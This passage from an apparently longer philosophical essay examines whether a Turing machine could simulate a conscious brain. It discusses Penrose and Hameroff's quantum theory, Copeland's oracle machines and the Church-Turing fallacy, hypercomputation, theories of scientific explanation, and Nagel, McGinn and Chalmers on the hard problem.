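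A more specific objection is that brains are too warm and wet for superpositions to last long enough. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy the relations within a superposition, a process called *decoherence*. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for about 10⁻¹³ seconds, over a hundred billion times less than the 25 milliseconds the theory needs. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had used the wrong model, in which the superposed states were much too far apart. Their corrections raised the time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still at least 250 times too short, and they relied on ordered water and other shielding around the microtubules to make up the difference. All these times were calculated rather than measured, and Penrose and Hameroff's theory depends on the shielding being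 real.

Physicists have also tested whether gravity causes collapse at all. In a model that Lajos Diósi developed from similar ideas, collapse gives charged particles small random kicks, which should make them emit faint radiation. Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. The model predicts more radiation if the mass of each atomic nucleus is less spread out. Its simplest version implies a spread of about 5 trillionths of a metre in the germanium crystal. From about two months of data, the team reported that the spread must be at least 54 trillionths, which rules that version out. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, which uses a large tank of liquid xenon in the same laboratory, reported a limit about five times tighter.

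Penrose responded to the germanium result by saying his version of collapse produces no radiation. If so, the experiments don't refute his idea, but they can no longer confirm it. Several of the same physicists applied the germanium result to microtubules in 2022 and concluded that a theory of consciousness based on the simplest collapse model is highly implausible.

Supporters most often cite evidence from anaesthesia. Hameroff believes that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College tested this on rats with epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. They gave the rats the anaesthetic gas isoflurane at 4 per cent and timed how long each took to lose the reflex of turning upright when placed on its back. After receiving epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average. The effect was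 large compared with the variation between rats, though the study was small.

This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in how isoflurane works. But microtubules also carry supplies to the synapses where neurons communicate, so a drug that stabilises them could change a rat's response to the gas without any quantum effect. Losing a reflex is also only an indirect sign of losing consciousness. Wiest argued in 2025 that results like this favour a quantum theory. But quantum effects in microtubules would not be enough to support Penrose's claim about simulation. A Turing machine could simulate them unless they followed the non-computable law that Penrose hopes physicists will discover.

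## The view that the mind may be a machine no computer can simulate

Copeland thinks the brain might be a machine that science could one day explain completely but no Turing machine could simulate. Unlike Penrose, who claims to know that no computer can simulate a conscious brain, he claims only that nobody knows whether one can. If he is right that the brain might be such a machine, Johnson-Laird's argument has a gap whether or not Penrose's arguments succeed.

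### Narrow and wide mechanism

In "Narrow versus Wide Mechanism" (2000), Copeland distinguishes two versions of *mechanism*, the view that the mind is a machine. *Narrow mechanism* holds that the mind is a machine equivalent to some Turing machine. *Wide mechanism* holds only that the mind is a machine, and leaves open whether any Turing machine can simulate it.

Mechanism is much older than Turing machines. In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French doctor Julien Offray de La Mettrie compared the human body to a machine that winds its own springs. He meant that a person's parts and their arrangement explain what the person does. He had no view about which mathematical functions those parts could compute, and someone today could accept his kind of explanation without having one either. Narrow mechanism therefore adds a claim about what the parts can compute, and that claim needs its own support.

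The claim that science can explain the mind does not imply narrow mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine equivalent to some Turing machine. If scientists described every part of the brain and how the parts affect one another, they would have explained the mind as a mechanism. Narrow mechanism would follow only if every possible mechanism were equivalent to some Turing machine, and Copeland offers the oracle machine as a counterexample.

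### How an oracle machine works

Turing introduced oracle machines in the doctoral thesis that he wrote at Princeton under Church's supervision. What sets them apart from ordinary Turing machines is one extra operation, which a part called the oracle carries out. Copeland uses the example of an oracle that gives the values of the halting function H, attached to a universal Turing machine. Suppose this machine needs to know whether Turing machine number 12 eventually halts when it starts with the number 5 on its tape:

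1. The machine writes 12 and 5 on a free stretch of tape, with a special marker at each end to show where the question begins and finishes.
2. An instruction in the program puts the machine into a special state, the call state.
3. The oracle receives the numbers between the markers. It puts the machine into one state, the 1-state, if H(12, 5) = 1, and into another, the 0-state, if H(12, 5) = 0.
4. The program continues from whichever state the machine is in. For example, it might print Y from the 1-state and N from the 0-state, and then halt.

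A program can call the oracle many times and use the answers in further calculations, so the machine can also compute other functions that no Turing machine can. One of them solves the decision problem from Turing's 1936 paper. To find out whether a formula is provable, the machine constructs a program that goes through all possible proofs one by one and halts if it finds one for that formula. It then uses the oracle to determine whether this program halts. If the answer is 0, the formula has no proof.

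An ordinary Turing machine could carry out steps 1, 2 and 4. At step 3 it would have to work out which state comes next, and to do this for every possible question it would have to compute H. Since no Turing machine computes H, none can simulate this oracle machine.

Even so, the machine has a precise description. The definition of H gives exactly one answer to every question, and the program is a finite list of instructions for handling symbols. The description doesn't specify the hardware. Turing said only that an oracle works by "unspecified means", but in 1936 he hadn't explained how the head of a Turing machine recognises a symbol either. When asked whether a universal Turing machine could be built, he once answered that it would have to be as big as the Albert Hall. He changed his mind after working with electronics during the war, and Copeland suggests that engineers may one day build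 oracle machines too.

The comparison slightly overstates the case for oracle machines. A person with a pencil can carry out every basic operation of a Turing machine, so there was never any doubt that something physical could, but nobody knows of anything that can do what the oracle does.

Copeland describes how an oracle could work if some physical quantity, which he calls charge, could take any real number as its value. The answers to all the possible questions, listed in a fixed order, can be written as the digits of a real number, such as 0.0110…, and some exact amount of charge would represent that number. A machine that stored this amount could answer any question by extracting the right digit. But the charge would have to be correct to infinitely many digits, and no one could calculate how much to put in.

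Another of his imaginary machines tests whether two numbers are equal, without using stored answers. It receives the numbers as two charges, reverses the sign of one, adds them, and prints 1 if the total is exactly zero and 0 if it isn't. No Turing machine can do this for all the numbers whose digits Turing machines can generate. A Turing machine can compare two numbers digit by digit, and if they differ it will eventually find out. But even if the first million digits agree, the next might not, so it can't establish in this way that the numbers are equal. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no other method a Turing machine could use will always work either. The task is easy for the charge machine because it compares the whole of both numbers at once.

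### Functionalism and the Chinese room

If the brain were an oracle machine, functionalism could still be true. Any material could serve as the oracle if it did the same thing when the machine called it. A functionalist could therefore say that a pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects, some of which depend on the oracle. In Johnson-Laird's argument, E (science can explain consciousness), M (the explanation is mathematical) and F (mental states are causal roles) would then all be true, but S would be false, because no Turing machine could simulate a conscious brain.

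Even in this case, consciousness might be a computation, since Copeland counts oracle machines as computers. Johnson-Laird's conclusion for functionalists would then be true, though not in the sense he seems to have intended. We could therefore learn that consciousness is a computation without knowing whether a digital computer could carry it out.

Copeland also thinks that Searle's Chinese room doesn't work against this kind of functionalism. The man in the room is supposed to carry out every step of the program himself, using only paper and pencil, but he can't carry out step 3 above. If he could do it by rote for every question, then by the Church-Turing thesis in its original sense, a Turing machine could compute H, which no Turing machine can do.

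Searle could put the oracle in the room, as a box that shows 1 or 0 when the man types in a question. The man would presumably still not understand Chinese. But he now does only part of the work, which makes it easier to reply that understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle's earlier answer to this reply was that the man could memorise the rules, but he couldn't memorise the oracle, because no finite set of rules would give all its answers.

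Searle claims that nothing purely formal is enough for a mind. This claim covers oracle machines too, because their programs are formal. But his Chinese room argument supports the claim only for programs a person can carry out by hand.

### The Church-Turing fallacy

Copeland uses the term *Church-Turing fallacy* for the belief that the Church-Turing thesis, or something Turing or Church proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. People are more likely to make this mistake because writers use "Church-Turing thesis" for several different claims. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland distinguishes the original thesis from the simulation thesis and from a thesis about machines that he calls the maximality thesis.

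| Thesis | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis | A Turing machine can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by an effective method | Few people doubt it |
| Maximality thesis | A clerk could calculate, by an effective method, every function that any machine can generate | False for some imaginary machines; open for machines that the laws of physics allow |
| Simulation thesis | A Turing machine can simulate any system that has a mathematical description | False for some imaginary systems; open for actual ones |

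Searle wrote in 1992 that the answer to whether a digital computer can simulate the brain is "demonstrably 'Yes'", because it follows from Church's thesis. Church's thesis is about what a clerk can compute, but Searle's version covers anything with "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps". The program of an oracle machine is a set of steps, so his version implies that a Turing machine could simulate an oracle machine, which is impossible. His argument would work only if a clerk could carry out the steps, and he gives no reason to think that a clerk could carry out the brain's steps.

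Paul and Patricia Churchland stated the thesis more carefully in 1983, writing that "whatever is computable is Turing computable". They then assumed "with some safety" that what the brain does is computable. If "computable" means that a clerk could calculate it, the argument is valid but assumes the very thing in dispute. The assumption is safe if the word means only that the brain responds in a systematic way, but then the thesis no longer applies. Copeland suspects that they had the second meaning in mind, since they wrote in 1990 that a computer could compute "any rule-governed input-output function". H is a counterexample to that claim, because it is rule-governed but no computer can compute it.

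Critics of artificial intelligence have accepted the same idea. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, thought that a digital computer could in principle reproduce any process that can be written as instructions for handling separate symbols. Oracle machines are counterexamples to his claim as well.

Others have offered an argument instead of just citing Turing. The computer scientist Allen Newell took the agreement between different definitions of effective calculability as evidence about what machines can do. But that agreement is evidence about effective methods, not about machines that work in other ways.

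Dennett gave a better argument in 1978. He wrote that psychologists who want to explain intelligence must eventually reach parts of the mind that need no intelligence, or they will have explained nothing. He thought these parts must be so simple that Church's thesis covers their tasks. Copeland accepts that the parts must be unintelligent but denies that this makes their tasks computable. The charge machine adds and compares quantities through physical processes alone, without any intelligence, yet it does something that no Turing machine can. Dennett is right that a psychological explanation must reach unintelligent parts, but the tasks of those parts need not be computable.

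### Did Johnson-Laird commit the fallacy?

Copeland gives Johnson-Laird's argument as a further example. But Searle and the Churchlands conclude outright that a computer could simulate the brain, whereas Johnson-Laird says what someone should believe *if* the thesis is correct. A conditional argument can still be invalid, though. If he meant the 1936 thesis, his conclusion doesn't follow from his assumptions, and Copeland's charge is fair.

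But Johnson-Laird seems to have meant the simulation thesis, and to have used the familiar name for this stronger claim, as many writers did in the 1980s. He lists the view that cognition needs non-computable procedures separately from the view that science cannot explain consciousness, so he doesn't seem to assume here that every scientific explanation must be an effective procedure. Without that assumption, he needs the simulation thesis to exclude non-computable procedures.

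On this reading, Johnson-Laird reasons correctly from a premise he hasn't defended. Readers may grant the premise merely because they have heard that logicians accept something called the Church-Turing thesis. Copeland's criticism applies to those readers, and to Johnson-Laird insofar as he expected them to grant the premise for that reason. It doesn't show that the premise is false.

### What Turing and Church believed

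Whether Turing held the simulation thesis, as some writers claim, is a separate question from whether it is true. In 1999 Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in *Scientific American* that oracle machines were among Turing's forgotten ideas, and connected them with research into machines that could do more than a universal Turing machine. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges writes in *Machines and Oracles* that he read the article "with amazement". Hodges thinks Turing never meant the oracle to be mechanical.

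Hodges has strong evidence in Turing's statement in the thesis that an oracle "cannot be a machine". Copeland replies that Turing often used "machine" to mean what people now call a Turing machine. In a 1947 lecture, for example, Turing explained that by a "machine process" he meant one that the machines of his 1936 paper could carry out. He also called the whole device, including the oracle, a new kind of machine. His statement in the thesis could mean that an oracle is not a Turing machine, which is certainly true, or that it is not a mechanism at all.

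Turing's purpose suggests that he wasn't designing anything. He used oracle machines in a short section of his thesis to prove that some mathematical problems lie outside a class he had defined. The oracle could solve any problem in that class, and he showed that a question about the oracle machines themselves was harder still. The proof only required him to suppose that oracles existed. In *Jack Copeland on Turing's oracle machines*, a discussion among logicians, Davis (2006) agreed that the machines were hypothetical. Copeland doesn't deny that Turing used them this way. He writes that in both 1936 and 1939 Turing was sorting mathematical problems into classes, and that whether anyone could build the machines didn't matter for this.

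Hodges uses Church's writings to address the wider question in *Did Church and Turing Have a Thesis about Machines?* (2006). In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church wrote that a sequence is computable if someone could devise a machine to write it out, "occupying a finite space and with working parts of a finite size". He then described a human calculator as "a kind of Turing machine". This makes the human calculator seem like one example of a more general idea of a finite machine, the reverse of Copeland's emphasis. Copeland replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Turing's paper contains no such finite-size requirements, and that Church was still writing about effective calculation. He finds no evidence of whether Church or Turing would have accepted a thesis about all physical systems.

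Turing's 1951 radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", may be the most useful evidence. He said a suitable digital computer could imitate a brain if the brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle predict by calculation. He admitted that people could reasonably challenge this assumption, and mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who thought quantum indeterminacy made such predictions impossible. So Turing seems to have expected that a computer could imitate the brain, as Hodges would say, but to have known that his 1936 results didn't prove it, as Copeland would say. The lack of proof matters more to Johnson-Laird's argument than what Turing believed.

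### Davis on hypercomputation

Copeland and Proudfoot coined the word *hypercomputation* for computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. Hypercomputation's best-known critic was Martin Davis, who had asked in a 1958 book how anyone could ever rule out discovering a device that did this. In a message that Ord (2004) quotes in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis still allowed that some unknown physical process might make it possible, but he thought there were problems even in understanding what this would mean.

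One problem with this view is that nobody could confirm from a machine's results alone that no computer can simulate it. Suppose a box says whether programs will halt, and every answer that anyone can check is right. Its testers would still have only a finite number of answers, and some Turing machine could give the same ones. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have built such a box, called an oracle. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an oracle, because no finite set of results could prove that a box adds correctly for all numbers either. People believe that calculators add because they understand how calculators work. To believe in an oracle, they would need physics to provide an equally good theory of how it works.

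Davis also complained that people who describe such machines usually supply the uncomputable part themselves. For instance, the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network of artificial neurons could compute functions that no computer can, if the strengths of its connections could be any real numbers. Davis points out that the network can do this because some of those strengths are themselves uncomputable numbers. He developed his criticisms in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* and *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*. The stored-charge oracle has the same weakness, since its answers are already in the charge.

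Copeland's machine that compares two charges avoids this objection because it has no uncomputable numbers built in. Its inputs can be ordinary numbers, such as one third, and the function is still uncomputable. But the machine needs unlimited precision, because it must detect any difference between the charges, however small, and no known instrument can do that.

Davis also applied his doubts to the mind. He wrote in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that brains carry out algorithms, and that whether they do anything else "remains unknown". He thought Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler hypothesis, favoured the view that they don't. Copeland could accept all of this. He never claimed that the brain does more than a Turing machine, and a preference for simplicity gives a reason to favour narrow mechanism but does not prove it.

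### Is a possibility enough?

One may still feel that Copeland has shown very little. It is logically possible that a brain contains an oracle, but it is also logically possible that it contains a fairy. The logician Philip Welch used this comparison to make a different point. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* reports his suggestion that proofs that hypercomputation is impossible may be like proofs that fairies are logically impossible, "damn hard to be convincing". The comparison helps both sides. Hypercomputation may be hard to rule out, but people don't usually take fairies seriously just because they can't prove that there are none.

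Copeland argues that whether a Turing machine can simulate the brain is an empirical question. Turing machines can compute only a small part of all mathematical functions, so natural processes might follow regularities that no Turing machine can compute. This doesn't make it likely that they do, since nobody thinks the laws of nature are a random sample of functions. He worries that psychologists who assume narrow mechanism from the start will never examine other models. Fodor, for example, wanted theories to include only mental processes that a Turing machine could in principle carry out. Psychologists who followed this rule would miss any mental process of another kind.

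This answer is enough against Searle's claim that simulation is demonstrably possible, but it is less effective against a more modest form of Johnson-Laird's argument. Scientists have simulated many processes once they understood them well, from planetary orbits to chemical reactions. Someone might infer that if scientists ever understood consciousness, they could *probably* simulate it too. The mere possibility of an oracle doesn't undermine this inference, which claims only that simulation is probable. But the evidence for it comes from what scientists have found in nature, and Turing's work of 1936 adds nothing to that evidence.

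A different reply relies on brains being finite. If a machine has a limited number of possible states and moves between them in separate steps, a list could show what it does next in every state. A Turing machine with this list on its tape could simulate the machine perfectly by looking up each step. This would work even if part of the machine were an oracle, because an oracle of limited size can answer only a limited number of questions.

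Copeland accepts the point but says it misses what is interesting about such a machine. There might be no way to fill in the list except by running the machine and recording what it does. Its design might also be easiest to understand as a way of computing an uncomputable function, limited only by time and materials. Similarly, people say that a pocket calculator multiplies, although it can't multiply numbers too long for its display. This is a reasonable defence of wide mechanism as a way of explaining the mind, but as a reply to Johnson-Laird it concedes a lot. He needs only that some program could simulate the brain, and the list would be part of such a program. Johnson-Laird would still have trouble with his third step, because a machine that looks everything up is organised very differently from a brain.

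The list is available only if the brain has a limited number of states, and it has infinitely many if its quantities vary continuously. Chalmers argued in 1996 that this makes no practical difference, because random disturbances drown out very small variations. If nothing smaller than one part in 10¹⁰ reliably affects what the system does, a Turing machine that works to one part in 10²⁰ will do just as well. Copeland objects that there may be no fixed limit. The disturbances might grow or shrink, and each increase in precision might need a new program that no general method could produce. In that case, some Turing machine would be precise enough for each level, but no single one would work for all of them. Chalmers's argument stands if there is a lowest level of disturbance, as seems likely in something as warm and crowded as a brain.

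### Computing without being digital

Someone who agrees that the brain computes may still doubt that it computes the way a laptop does. Piccinini (2003) points out in *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain* that supporters of computational theories often mean different things by them. Some think the brain is like a desktop computer that can run many programs, others that it is a set of networks that each compute one function, and others that computation takes place in the branches of single neurons. He wants evidence from neuroscience to settle which of these views, if any, is right.

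In a 2013 paper, Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar concluded from this evidence that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analogue. A digital computer works on strings of digits, and every digit belongs to one of a few definite types. McCulloch and Pitts's 1s and 0s fit this description, but they depend on dividing time into equal steps that all the neurons share. Real neurons have no common clock. Usually the rate at which a neuron fires matters, and sometimes the exact timing does. If a neuron fires eight times in a tenth of a second, there is no correct way to divide that time into places for 1s and 0s, so the neuron hasn't produced any particular string of digits. Its signal also consists of separate pulses, so it isn't a smoothly varying quantity like the voltage in an analogue computer.

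Piccinini and Bahar's conclusion counts against the claim that the brain *is* a digital computer, but it leaves open whether a Turing machine could simulate the brain. Kelvin's tide predictor isn't digital either, yet a digital computer can do its job. A program can store the time of each pulse to any number of decimal places and calculate when the next will come, as neuroscientists routinely do with models of neurons.

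The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru apply a similar idea to consciousness. In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), they defend what they call biological computationalism, the view that consciousness depends on a way of computing found in living brains. This way of computing mixes separate events, such as the firing of a neuron, with continuous processes, such as the spread of chemicals and electric fields through fluid. It also has no neat division into levels, as Seth argued of brains, because molecules, cells and networks constantly affect one another. Milinkovic and Aru think brains developed this organisation partly because it saves energy, and they doubt that present AI systems could have conscious processing of the kind found in living things.

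Weather has both features too. Air pressure and temperature vary continuously, and small eddies and large storms affect one another, yet forecasters simulate the weather every day. Their simulations are approximate, and a simulation of a brain might need far more detail, because a model that left out the brain's molecules could mispredict how its networks behave. Simulating a brain could therefore take more computation than any real computer can do. But a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape, so the amount of computation alone doesn't put a simulation beyond it.

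Milinkovic and Aru's view is therefore closer to Searle's than to the possibility that interests Copeland. They can accept that a digital computer could simulate a conscious brain while denying that it would compute in the way consciousness requires. To argue from biological computation to a mind that no Turing machine can simulate, someone would have to find a brain process that no program can even approximate. Neither Milinkovic and Aru's argument nor Piccinini and Bahar's depends on such a process existing.

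## What a scientific explanation has to supply

Penrose and Copeland both challenge the second step of Johnson-Laird's argument. The first step, that whatever science can explain has a mathematical description, seems safer, but that depends on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have never agreed on. A stronger version of the first step requires the description to be a procedure for calculating what will happen, which would make the second step trivial.

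### Accounts of explanation

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and a statement of the circumstances. Suppose a sealed iron pipe full of water bursts on a cold night. Water expands when it freezes, a pipe like this bursts if the water inside expands, and the water in this pipe froze, so the pipe burst. This explanation contains no numbers, though an engineer could add some.

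This account supports Johnson-Laird's view. A Turing machine can check whether a formal proof follows the rules of logic, so it can search through all proofs from a fixed set of laws. If the laws and a finite statement of the circumstances imply what a system will do in every case, the search will eventually find each answer. So if scientists could deduce *every* response of a brain from one set of laws, a Turing machine could deduce them all too.

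If a brain had an oracle for the halting function H, scientists could state exactly what the oracle does, but no fixed set of true laws is enough to prove every value of H. Some of the oracle's answers would therefore remain unexplained in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, even if scientists understood how the whole brain worked.

Many explanations in biology describe how something works. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, a mechanistic explanation appeals to a system's components, their functions and their organisation. Photosynthesis is an example. In the seventeenth century the chemist Jan Baptist van Helmont grew a willow in a tub for five years. The tree gained more than 160 pounds, but the soil lost only about two ounces. Biologists can now explain where the added weight came from. The leaves take in carbon dioxide from the air, and the roots take in water. Chlorophyll in the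 leaves absorbs sunlight, and the plant uses the energy to split the water and make sugar. It then builds wood from the sugar.

This is a good explanation of where the wood came from, even though nobody can use it alone to calculate how much a willow will weigh in five years or where its next branch will grow. A defender of the first step can reply that leaves consist of molecules, and that physicists have equations for molecules, so a mathematical description exists whether or not biologists use it. This is probably the best reason to accept the step, but it relies on physics. The biologists' success in explaining growth doesn't show that a Turing machine could solve the physicists' equations.

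Statistical explanations require mathematics. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, which explains why a hospital's supply is about half as radioactive after eight days and a quarter as radioactive after sixteen. Physicists can't calculate when a particular atom will decay. A program that uses random numbers can produce a typical sequence of decays, but it would match the actual sequence only by luck.

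An explanation can even cite a cause that usually doesn't produce the effect. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so a doctor should predict that a patient with untreated syphilis won't get it. If the patient does get it, the syphilis is still part of the explanation.

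*Odifreddi on Church's Thesis*, a summary posted to a mailing list for logicians, describes a result the logician Georg Kreisel proved about systems in which the present state determines the probability of each possible next state. If a Turing machine can compute these probabilities, it can also compute any endless sequence of states whose probability is above zero. This doesn't cover endless tosses of a fair coin, because each particular sequence of heads and tails has a probability of zero. The result also doesn't apply to quantum physics.

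### Kreisel's question

Kreisel (1974), in *A notion of mechanistic theory*, considered whether the predictions of a physical theory are always computable from its data. According to *The Computable Universe Hypothesis* (2010), his criterion is that a model's predictions are computable if a single Turing machine can calculate every observable number from the data, whatever the data are. The data may be real numbers with infinitely many digits, so the machine receives as many digits as it needs and must calculate the prediction to any required number of decimal places.

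Laws can determine the future without making it computable. For example, a law could govern an endless row of empty, numbered urns so that one minute from now, urn number n will contain a ball if Turing machine number n eventually halts on a blank tape, and will stay empty otherwise. The present state determines the next one, but no Turing machine can compute which urns will contain balls. *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* invites readers to invent deterministic systems of this kind for fun, but adds that there is little to gain from them unless they bear on real physical systems.

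For many familiar laws, we can calculate what the law predicts by repeatedly improving a guess. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its present size. The first guess is that x stays at 1. Its rate of growth would then be 1, so after a time t it would have reached 1 + t. If we take 1 + t as the rate instead, x reaches 1 + t + t²/2, and another round adds t³/6. When t is 1, the successive guesses are 1, 2, 2.5, 2.667 and 2.708, and the true value is about 2.718. If the rate doesn't change too sharply with x, we can calculate in advance how many rounds will give the required accuracy. A Turing machine can therefore calculate what any law of this sort predicts, as long as the rate and the starting value are computable.

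Other laws specify an outcome without giving any steps towards it. For example, physicists might explain where a ball comes to rest by saying that it settles at a lowest point of a groove. A theorem that the mathematician Ernst Specker proved in 1959 implies that there could be a groove whose height a Turing machine could compute at every point, but whose lowest points were all at uncomputable distances from the end. *Physical unknowables* connects the theorem with the principle of least action, which physicists use to find an object's path by looking for the one that minimises a certain quantity. The theorem would hardly matter for a real ball, because a Turing machine could still find a place where the height was within a billionth of a millimetre of the minimum, and friction would stop the ball less exactly than that.

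Kreisel's criterion also rules out some harmless models. One example in *The Computable Universe Hypothesis* is a model of a planet orbiting its star, which gives the planet's position as an angle that rises to 360 degrees and then drops back to 0. Suppose an orbit takes a year, and a Turing machine reads the time since the start, in years, one digit at a time. So far it has read 0.99999, with no other digit after the decimal point. The angle is just under 360 if a smaller digit turns up later, but 0 if the nines never end. The machine can't give even a rough answer until a smaller digit turns up, which may never happen. But nothing unusual happens to the planet at that moment. If the model instead gave the planet's distance north and east of the star, a Turing machine could compute both numbers. So a model may fail Kreisel's criterion because of how scientists describe a process, rather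 than because of the process itself.

*Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) reports that Kreisel proposed in a 1970 footnote that a problem about colliding bodies might lead to a function no Turing machine can compute. But *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) attributes to him the hypothesis that a model that calculates finitely many observable quantities from finitely many others is always computable if it matches what people observe.

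A theory that made non-computable predictions could still be scientific. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, first published in 1986, Geroch and Hartle (2018) compare computable numbers with measurable ones, which a technician could find to any accuracy by following finite instructions for an experiment. A theory might predict a measurable number that isn't computable. Physicists could still test it, because the first ten digits of any number are a finite list, and mathematicians might find a way to calculate them, though the next ten might require a new idea. Such a theory would be harder to use than present ones, but it could pass or fail tests as they do, and it could explain what people observed. The stronger version of the first step is therefore false, unless one refuses to call such a theory an explanation.

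### Why a model of digestion isn't a theory of computing stomachs

Astronomers can compute the orbit of Mars without supposing that Mars computes it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation*, distinguishes computational models like theirs from explanations that attribute computation to the system itself. A program might calculate every minute how much acid a stomach contains and how much of a meal it has broken down, but the stomach breaks down the meal without calculating anything. Shagrir (2006) likewise gives digestive systems and planetary systems as examples of physical systems that don't compute.

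Colombo and Piccinini suggest distinguishing computation from other processes by whether the process has to act on a particular kind of material. Different kinds of pump can circulate blood, but they all have to move blood, and a stomach also has to work on particular substances. A computing system follows a rule for changing one state into another, and the rule applies to states of any material that can vary in the right way.

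Models in psychology and neuroscience usually include the further claim that the system computes. Colombo and Piccinini give the example of a honeybee choosing flowers. In the model, the bee's brain predicts how much nectar a flower of a given colour will yield, compares this with what the bee finds, and uses the error to improve the prediction. A simple rule for this is:

new prediction = old prediction + r × (nectar found − old prediction)

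Here r is the learning rate. If the bee expects 2 units from blue flowers, finds 6, and has a learning rate of 0.25, it will expect 3 units next time. Researchers use the rule to forecast the bee's behaviour, but they also think that a circuit in its brain actually works out the error, and that a chemical called octopamine drives the circuit's activity. Climate scientists, by contrast, don't claim that clouds work out the quantities in a climate model.

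Pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes, would erase the distinction. On this view, the tides compute their own height from the position of the Moon. Consciousness would also be a computation, but only in the sense that digestion is one, so we would learn nothing special about minds. Piccinini argues that only the most trivial forms of pancomputationalism are true, and that these are irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

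### Theories as effective procedures

Johnson-Laird's demand that psychologists state their theories as effective procedures would make the stronger version of the first step true in psychology. In a passage George Miller quotes in the London Review of Books, Johnson-Laird wrote that if the study of cognition is to have its Newtonian revolution, "qualitative explanations will have to be abandoned in place of effective procedures". This demand could be a rule about how psychologists should work or a claim about what minds are like.

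Requiring a theory to be programmable is useful as a rule of method. A psychologist might say that people remember what matters to them. To turn this claim into a program, she would have to specify how the mind works out what matters, and she might discover that she didn't know. Miller adds that a computer lets psychologists demonstrate what their theories imply. Unlike a vague theory, which can seem to fit any result, a program produces definite results that may turn out to be wrong.

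But a rule of method can't guarantee that minds will fit it. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. A psychologist who accepts only theories stated as effective procedures will likewise end up only with theories that a computer can run, and she makes the same mistake if she concludes that the mind itself must be computable.

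If the demand is instead a claim about the mind, it needs evidence, and the successes of computational psychology mostly concern cognition. Miller says cognitive scientists separate knowing from feeling and willing as an idealisation, like ignoring wind resistance when working out the laws of gravity. This may be a sensible way to study reasoning, but it gives little reason to think that the same kind of theory will explain feeling. Johnson-Laird allows that the mind might use non-computable procedures, so it is more natural to read his demand as a rule of method, which can't support the first step of his argument.

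### Is consciousness beyond explanation?

Some philosophers doubt Johnson-Laird's starting assumption that science can explain consciousness. Nagel argued in 1974 that scientists make progress by leaving particular points of view behind. People see lightning as a flash, but a Martian without eyes could understand equally well that it is an electrical discharge. What it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes seems to exist only from the bat's point of view, so a description that leaves out that point of view also leaves out the experience it was meant to explain. Nagel accepted that experiences could be physical, but he thought nobody yet understood how.

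Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people will never be able to explain how the brain produces consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain does so, but that human minds can't grasp it, much as monkeys can't grasp what an electron is. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but not their neurons. When they study brains, they observe only physical things, and they need only further physical things to explain what they observe. McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor the study of brains can reveal the property that connects the brain to consciousness. His argument may underestimate scientists, who have often invented concepts that nobody could have predicted from earlier ones.

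Chalmers thinks the obstacle to explaining consciousness is the kind of explanation that physical science offers. Chemists can explain why water flows, freezes and boils by describing its molecules, and that leaves nothing about water unexplained. Neuroscientists might explain in the same way how people tell colours apart or report their feelings. But that would not explain why these processes come with experience, which Chalmers calls the hard problem.

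He supports this with an argument about *zombies*, creatures physically identical to people but without any experience. *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* sets it out in steps:

1. If zombies are possible, then physicalism, the view that conscious states are nothing over and above states of the brain, is false.
2. People can coherently imagine zombies.
3. What people can coherently imagine is possible, so zombies are possible.
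4. So physicalism is false.

The zombie argument does not require that zombies exist or that the laws of nature allow them. If conscious states were just brain states, a brain in those states without consciousness would be as impossible as H₂O without water.

Physicalists can reply that imagination is an unreliable guide here, and that they have independent evidence for their view. Pain makes people pull their hands away from hot stoves. As far as scientists know, every physical event, including a hand movement, has purely physical causes. So pain must be physical too, unless such movements regularly have two separate causes. Pain doesn't seem like activity in neurons, but this proves little, because it would seem exactly as it does now if it were. The argument from pain's effects is a good reason to think that zombies are impossible. *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* advises physicalists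 to look for a hidden contradiction in the story about zombies, but doesn't find one.

Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't solve the hard problem, because it gives a reason to believe that a pain is a certain brain state without explaining why that state hurts. To illustrate what may be missing, the same chapter describes Louis, a scientist who knows every physical fact about wine and tasting but has never drunk wine. When he tries some, he learns what it tastes like. Physicalists can say that he has learned about a familiar physical state in a new way, as someone who knows Eric Blair might learn that he is George Orwell. They then have to admit that there is something science couldn't have taught him. But his ignorance is no reason to think that a computer couldn't simulate his brain while he drinks.

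If science can't explain consciousness, Johnson-Laird's argument doesn't show whether a computer could simulate it. McGinn's hidden property might follow rules that a computer could carry out, even though no human would ever understand why those rules produced experience.

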